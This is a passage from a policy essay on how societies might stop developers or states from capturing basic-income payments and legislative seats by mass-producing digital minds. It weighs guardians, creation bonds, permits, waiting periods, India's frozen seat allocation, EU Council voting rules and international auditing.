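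Finding someone suitable to appoint the guardian is difficult. A's government depends partly on the developer's taxes. National legislators answer to human voters, many of whom would rather not pay for the minds, and the national government may run minds of its own. The minds could elect the guardian, but if they had been engineered to be loyal to the developer, the developer would effectively make the choice.

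Since everyone who could appoint the guardian has an interest in the choice, the appointment should probably involve several parties with opposed interests. A court could choose from candidates nominated by the legislature, animal and human welfare charities, and minds with a history of independence. The guardian could serve one long term and agree not to work for a developer afterward. Social Security beneficiaries can appeal the choice of a payee, and a mind or an outsider acting for it should likewise be able to challenge the guardian.

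Learning what the minds want would also be difficult. A guardian cannot interview 10 million minds, and it should not let the developer pick which ones it meets. It could choose 1,000 at random from the register, but if they were all copies with the same opinions, this would be little better than interviewing one. Interviewing some minds from each copy group would tell it more, though a developer might still have taught every group what to say.

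A right to move would help the guardian as well as the trustee, because minds that had left their developer would probably be better witnesses. Most foster children whose benefits the states took never knew about it, according to Kasieta, who has campaigned against the practice since leaving care. Minds that had moved could similarly tell the guardian about things that minds still under the developer's control did not know or were afraid to mention.

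A guardian might also wrongly assume that digital minds want what humans want. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose only wish might be that a particular red button is pressed at least once, or that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would not care about companionship or leisure. But if the guardian asked only for what the minds said they wanted, a developer could build minds that wanted almost nothing, and the guardian would have no reason to object to how the developer treated them.

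Telling the guardian to act in the minds' "best interests" would not settle what the guardian must do. Social Security payees already work under that standard, and in *Keffeler* the Supreme Court deferred to the Social Security Administration's view that meeting a child's basic needs satisfied it, even if the child was left with no savings. Washington's highest court had doubted that reimbursing the state for their care ever served the children. A law for digital minds should therefore list some protections that apply whatever a mind says it wants, such as notice before deletion and regular statements of its account. Beyond these, the guardian could follow the minds' stated wishes, giving more weight to the wishes of minds that had lived outside their developer's control.

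## Limiting creation and freezing the count

Trustees and guardians look after minds that already exist. By the time a developer has made 10 million of them, the humans' payments have halved. A country could act earlier by making it expensive or illegal to create minds in large numbers, or by refusing to count new ones for some time.

Shulman and Bostrom argue for limits on creation using the example of people who could make a baby every few minutes. If even a few of them did so without the means to support the children, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Governments might therefore require prospective parents to post "a bond adequate to meet the needs of offspring", or hand out a fixed quota of permits. Humans multiply so slowly that a universal safety net would need such limits only in the very long run. Bostrom and Shulman write that with digital minds it would need them in the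 short run.

### What a bond has to cover

"The needs of offspring" suggests a bond that pays for the mind's upkeep. Hosting costs $1,000 a year in the running example, and $20,000 invested at 5 percent interest pays for that forever. Such a bond would protect the mind if its developer went bankrupt or lost interest. It would also prevent capture if the state paid only those who could not support themselves, because a mind with prepaid hosting would not qualify.

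A basic income, however, goes to everyone, whatever they own. If 10 million minds share the fund, each receives $6,000 a year. At 5 percent interest, that income paid forever is worth $120,000 today. A developer that posts a $20,000 bond and keeps the whole payment recovers the bond in three years and four months. If creating a mind costs almost nothing and its work covers its running costs, the developer profits whenever the bond is below $120,000.

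| Interest rate | Bond that pays for hosting at $1,000 a year | Bond that offsets a payment of $6,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| 5 percent | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 8 percent | $12,500 | $75,000 |

The gap between the two bonds also widens as hardware gets cheaper. If hosting fell to $100 a year, a $2,000 bond earning 5 percent would cover it, but the developer could still take $6,000 a year.

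Even $120,000 may be too little, depending on what the state does with the interest. If the state spends it on something else, the developer breaks even, but each human still receives $6,000 instead of $12,000. If the state adds it to the fund, the fund grows to $180 billion a year and everyone's payment rises to $9,000. The developer then profits again, because it has posted $120,000 for payments worth $180,000. Only a bond of $240,000 prevents both the developer's profit and the cut in payments to humans. The interest then doubles the fund, each human gets the original $12,000, and the developer receives what its money would have earned elsewhere.

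A bond of $2.4 trillion for 10 million minds would in practice ban their creation. If a trustee already keeps the payments away from the developer, the upkeep bond is enough to prevent capture, and the larger bond only protects the other recipients' shares. If the developer got its bond back when a mind stopped running, it would have a financial reason to delete the mind. The state could instead refund an upkeep bond once the mind supported itself outside the developer's control, which would reward the developer for letting it go.

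### Permits and illegal copies

A bond is harder to set when the claim is for seats. If each seat is worth $1 billion a year to whoever controls it, A's 45 extra seats are worth $4,500 a year for each of the 10 million minds, which adds $90,000 to the bond. But $1 billion a year would be far too low a value for the seat that completes a majority.

A quota limits the number of minds directly. Suppose the country issues 100,000 permits a year, one for every hundred humans, and the developer in A gets them all. A would still gain seats, but more slowly, with 10.9 after one year, 18 after ten and 55 after a century. If the country instead issued 10,000 permits a year to each province, and nobody could sell them across provincial borders, every province would stay at 10 seats.

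The country could also auction the permits. Developers that expected to keep their minds' payments would bid up to what the payments were worth, so the public would recover the money in advance. But the developers that planned to take the most from their minds would outbid those that meant to leave the money alone.

Someone will break a quota, and the country will have to decide what to do with the extra minds. Deleting them would kill beings that have done nothing wrong, and denying them payments might kill them too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds, which would avoid both outcomes. If 10 million unlicensed minds neither voted nor counted toward seats, nobody would gain politically by making them. A developer that wanted only their payments would still have a reason to make them, so the country would still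 need the trustee.

The rule could also hurt minds that are copied against their will. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the abuses that could happen unseen inside a computer, and say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. If a thief copied an independent digital accountant a thousand times, the accountant should keep its whole vote, and the copies should be able to earn votes by living independently for years, like the billionaire's copy in province B. That would do little to restore the thief's incentive to copy, because the copies could vote only after the thief had lost control of them.

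### The objection from reproductive freedom

Shulman and Bostrom concede that limits like these would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans as they are now. They defend the limits with the same test, imagining humans who could multiply as fast as software. Bostrom and Shulman also compare the limits to campaign finance laws, which may restrict billionaires' speech because their money lets them speak so much more than anyone else.

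The comparison suggests a rule based on how much someone reproduces, whether they are human or digital. A law could require anyone who creates more than twenty dependents to post a bond for each additional one. This would affect very few humans, but a developer would reach the limit almost immediately. A company also has a weak claim to reproductive freedom, because it makes minds to sell their work.

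A digital mind that wants a child has a much better claim, and it should not need $240,000 to have one. But an allowance of twenty children each, though harmless among humans, would fail badly among digital minds. A thousand minds could each create twenty others, which could each create twenty more the same afternoon, and after three rounds there would be over 8 million. Human families grow slowly mainly because children take about twenty years to become parents. If the law made each mind wait until it was twenty years old to use its allowance, the same three rounds would take sixty years. A legislature could apply this rule to everyone without changing anything for most humans.

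### Inspecting private computers

A mind can be created on any sufficiently powerful computer, so Bostrom and Shulman conclude that enforcing limits on creation requires society to be able to govern what happens on all hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned machines. They compare the inspectors this would require to the services that protect children from abuse. The inspectors could be digital minds that forget what they have seen, as described earlier, and the authorities could publish the inspectors' source code so that owners could verify how they work. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

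Many people would find this intrusive even with forgetful inspectors. But preventing capture takes much less surveillance than preventing cruelty. Ten million minds at $1,000 a year use $10 billion of computing annually, which is hard to hide, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centers. Someone who secretly runs ten minds at home may be mistreating them, but ten minds are too few to change how seats are apportioned. A hidden mind also cannot collect a payment or add to the census. The state could therefore charge the bond when a mind registers for a claim, and would not have to search computers whose owners claimed nothing.

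This would not work under a representation penalty, where a province gains by hiding its minds. It would also work less well if hosting became very cheap. At $1 a year each, the 10 million minds would need only $10 million of computing a year, spread across machines that inspectors might never visit.

### Waiting before a mind counts

A country could let developers create minds freely but count each one only after a waiting period, such as the seven years in Schwitzgebel's example. That wait would still leave most of the value of a captured payment. At 5 percent interest, $6,000 a year is worth $120,000 today if it starts now and about $85,000 if it starts in seven years. If the minds earn nothing and the developer pays $1,000 a year to host each one, the wait would have to last about 37 years to eliminate the profit. If their work covers the hosting, the developer would profit however long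 the wait.

Waiting periods are more useful for seats. A developer could no longer create a population the day before the census. The other provinces would have seven years to change the law, though they would need a register of new minds to know that a change was necessary.

The waiting period should run on calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom regard the time a mind experiences as the right measure of how much it gains from a longer life, but a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience seven years in under three days. The count should also stop whenever the developer pauses the mind. Otherwise the developer could qualify 10 million minds by keeping their files in storage for seven years at almost no cost. Each copy would need to start its own wait, or the developer could run one mind for seven years and copy it 10 million times on the last day.

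### India's frozen seats

India has gone further and tied seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to an old census. Its constitution requires each state's seats to be adjusted to its population after every census, but in 1976 the 42nd Amendment fixed each state's share at its 1971 level. According to *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* (Patel, 2026), this protected states that promoted smaller families from losing seats to those that did not. The freeze was supposed to last until the first census after 2000, but in 2001 the 84th Amendment extended it to the first census after 2026, to keep encouraging states to stabilize their populations.

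India's freeze was not a defense against capture, since nobody controls an Indian newborn's future vote. But a country with digital minds would want the same mechanism, because once the count is frozen, another inhabitant adds nothing to a state's claim.

In April 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government tried to make India's parliamentary seats proportional to population again. The bill won 298 votes to 230 but failed because it needed 352. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, a brief for the institute PRS Legislative Research, calculated how the 2011 census would have changed the allocation if the house had stayed the same size. Tamil Nadu in the south would have dropped from 39 seats to 32, and Uttar Pradesh in the north would have risen from 80 to 89.

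India's 132nd Amendment bill would increase every state's seats by half and freeze each state's share until 2051. It passed the lower house on 1 December 2026 by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house two days later by 177 to 65. At least 14 state legislatures must ratify it before the President can assent (Nair, 2026, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*). Reuters calls ratification a formality because Modi's alliance has enough votes (*India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map*, 2026).

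The table compares the new bill with Surya and Sriram's projection for a house of about the same size based on the 2011 census. The last column is one and a half times the current figure, before rounding.

| State | Seats now | Enlarged house, 2011 census | Enlarged house, frozen shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 48 | 58.5 |
| Kerala | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 133 | 120 |
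| Bihar | 40 | 69 | 60 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 46 | 37.5 |

The freeze makes votes less equal as populations diverge. Members from Tamil Nadu represent an average of 1.6 million people each, and members from Uttar Pradesh 2.5 million (Mohan, 2026, *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India's electoral map*). A resident of Tamil Nadu therefore has about one and a half times the representation of a resident of Uttar Pradesh. Across states, the standard deviation of population per representative has grown from about 379,000 in 1971 to about 813,000 (Law and Other Things, *Delimitation and the 1976 Settlement*). By 2051, the states' shares of seats will be based on a census taken eighty years earlier.

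India's freeze has also been hard to end. Parliament has set an end date three times, about 25 years ahead each time, and states that benefit from the freeze have had a say in each extension. A country that froze its count because of digital minds might have the same difficulty.

In the ten-province country, freezing the count at the last census before the developer built its minds would hold A at 10 seats. But if B's human population then grew to 3 million while the other provinces stayed the same, B would have a quarter of the country's humans and a tenth of its seats. Counting only humans would also hold A at 10 seats, without underrepresenting B. A country that wants to count some digital minds could freeze only the digital part of the count and keep updating the human part.

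The date of such a freeze matters. If A already had 1 million minds on that date, it would keep its 18 seats as long as the human populations stayed the same. Announcing a future date would encourage developers to create as many minds as they could before then. India chose a census that was already five years old, so no state could change its figures in response.

It also matters who can change the date. India's failed April bill would have let Parliament decide by a simple majority when to reallocate seats and which census to use. Surya and Sriram point out that this could have given the choice to the government of the day. A government with that power can pick whichever genuine census suits it best, without having to falsify one.

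### States that run both the minds and the count

All these rules assume that an authority above the controller holds the bond, issues the permits and tracks the time. If A's government runs the minds, the national government can do this. A province cannot do it to itself, for the same reason that a state cannot correct its own total by reallocating prisoners. If the national government runs the minds, it would post the bond with its own treasury and issue its own permits.

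Its human citizens would then have to rely on their courts and elections. Other countries would also have a stake wherever population counts in relations between states. The clearest case is the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. The Council decides about 80 percent of its legislative work by qualified majority (Council of the European Union, *Voting system*). A proposal passes if 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it (Ehin 2025, *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*). To block a proposal on population alone, at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population must oppose it.

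Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States’ population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024) gives the EU's population for the 2025 votes as 451 million, of which Germany had 18.49 percent, or about 83 million. If the EU counted digital minds, Germany would need about 115 million of them to pass 35 percent, after which it could block any law decided by qualified majority with the support of any three other states. A state with half a million people would need about 240 million minds. Neither could pass a law without 15 member states in favor, because minds don't add to the number of states. This requirement limits the damage, but a permanent veto would still be valuable.

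Counting the population on a single day would make the scheme cheaper. The Council updates its population figures every January, using the data that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, has by the previous 30 September, according to a draft decision (Council of the European Union, 2025). The figures for 2025 describe the population on 1 January 2024. If a mind qualified as a resident simply by running on that day, running 115 million minds for the day would cost about $315 million and give Germany its veto for a year. Using the average population over the whole year would raise the cost to $115 billion.

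A government might not need to run any minds. Eurostat compiles its figures from data supplied by national statistics offices, and a dishonest office could report minds that do not exist. In the ten-province country, if A conducted its own census and reported 20 million imaginary minds, it would get 70 of the 100 seats. Its creation cost, the one term in the capture condition that always works against the controller, would be zero. Padding a human census requires inventing households at addresses that a sceptic can visit, but a data center looks much the same whether it holds 20 million minds or none.

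By checking chips and electricity use, outside auditors could at least estimate the most minds A could run. They might find that its data centers could run at most 4 million at human speed. A could answer that it was running 10 million minds at 40 percent speed, and this might be true, so the rules would have to set a minimum speed. The auditors would also need to see what the computers were doing, since the same machines could be used for other work, such as weather forecasting.

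Governments dislike letting foreign auditors into their data centers, but the rules can give them a reason to do so by crediting a state only for minds that auditors have verified. This works because a state that wants to inflate its count needs the auditors' approval, whereas a state trying to escape a representation penalty would want them to find nothing.

States could also inspect each other. The other nine provinces lose seats when A inflates its count, so they have a good reason to inspect it carefully. The treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman describe could carry out the inspections. If the two sides cannot safely build a bot together, the less advanced side could design it and the more advanced side could check and accept it. That prevents the stronger side from hiding a flaw in the bot, but fails if the weaker side can't build a good enough one. Inspectors from a province with its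 own inflated population might also agree to overlook A's, much as Zuckerman feared that members of Congress would leave each other's states alone. The inspectors should therefore come mainly from places that host few digital minds.

Fixing each state's share by treaty would remove the need for inspection. The EU Council did this until November 2014. Germany, France, Britain and Italy had 29 votes each, Malta had 3, and a decision needed 260 of the 352 votes. No state could have gained a vote by adding inhabitants, digital or human. But according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, a Maltese citizen's vote carried about 20 times the weight of a German's. The Lisbon Treaty replaced the fixed votes with the population rule. Returning to fixed votes would restore an inequality that the members had agreed to remove.

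A cap on growth might be a better compromise. If no state's counted population could rise by more than 1 percent a year, and the other states stayed the same size, Germany would need about 87 years to pass 35 percent of the total. States could make an exception for human immigrants, whom other governments can check more easily than digital minds.

### Moving to a lenient state

A developer that faces a $240,000 bond in one country might create its minds in another that requires none. The first country can partly protect itself by requiring minds made abroad to post the same bond and begin the same wait when they enter, so that the developer gains nothing by making them elsewhere and bringing them in. The lenient country's human taxpayers then fund any payments it offers.

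Population-based claims are harder to protect internationally, because a state with lenient rules on creating digital minds would attract more of them and gain data centers, tax revenue and votes in any body that counts population. Other governments would then be tempted to relax their own rules. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated competition favors whatever reproduces best in the very short run. They also note that organizations of selfless minds with a common goal could spread across many countries and survive action by any one of them. A developer with copies spread evenly across twenty countries would lose only a twentieth of its minds if one country shut it down.

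A state might shelter a million minds that had escaped a cruel developer, and a population count would treat it the same as a state that had manufactured them. Other countries could help pay for hosting the refugees without giving the state more votes, at least until the refugees had lived there independently for some years. States that only wanted votes would then have no reason to do the same, while the humane reason to take in refugees would remain.

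Withholding votes would also work against lenient states that manufacture minds. A country cannot easily stop a neighbor from creating digital minds, but it can refuse to join any treaty that gives votes for them. If the treaty already exists, its members would have to agree to change it before any of them had enough digital minds to block the change.
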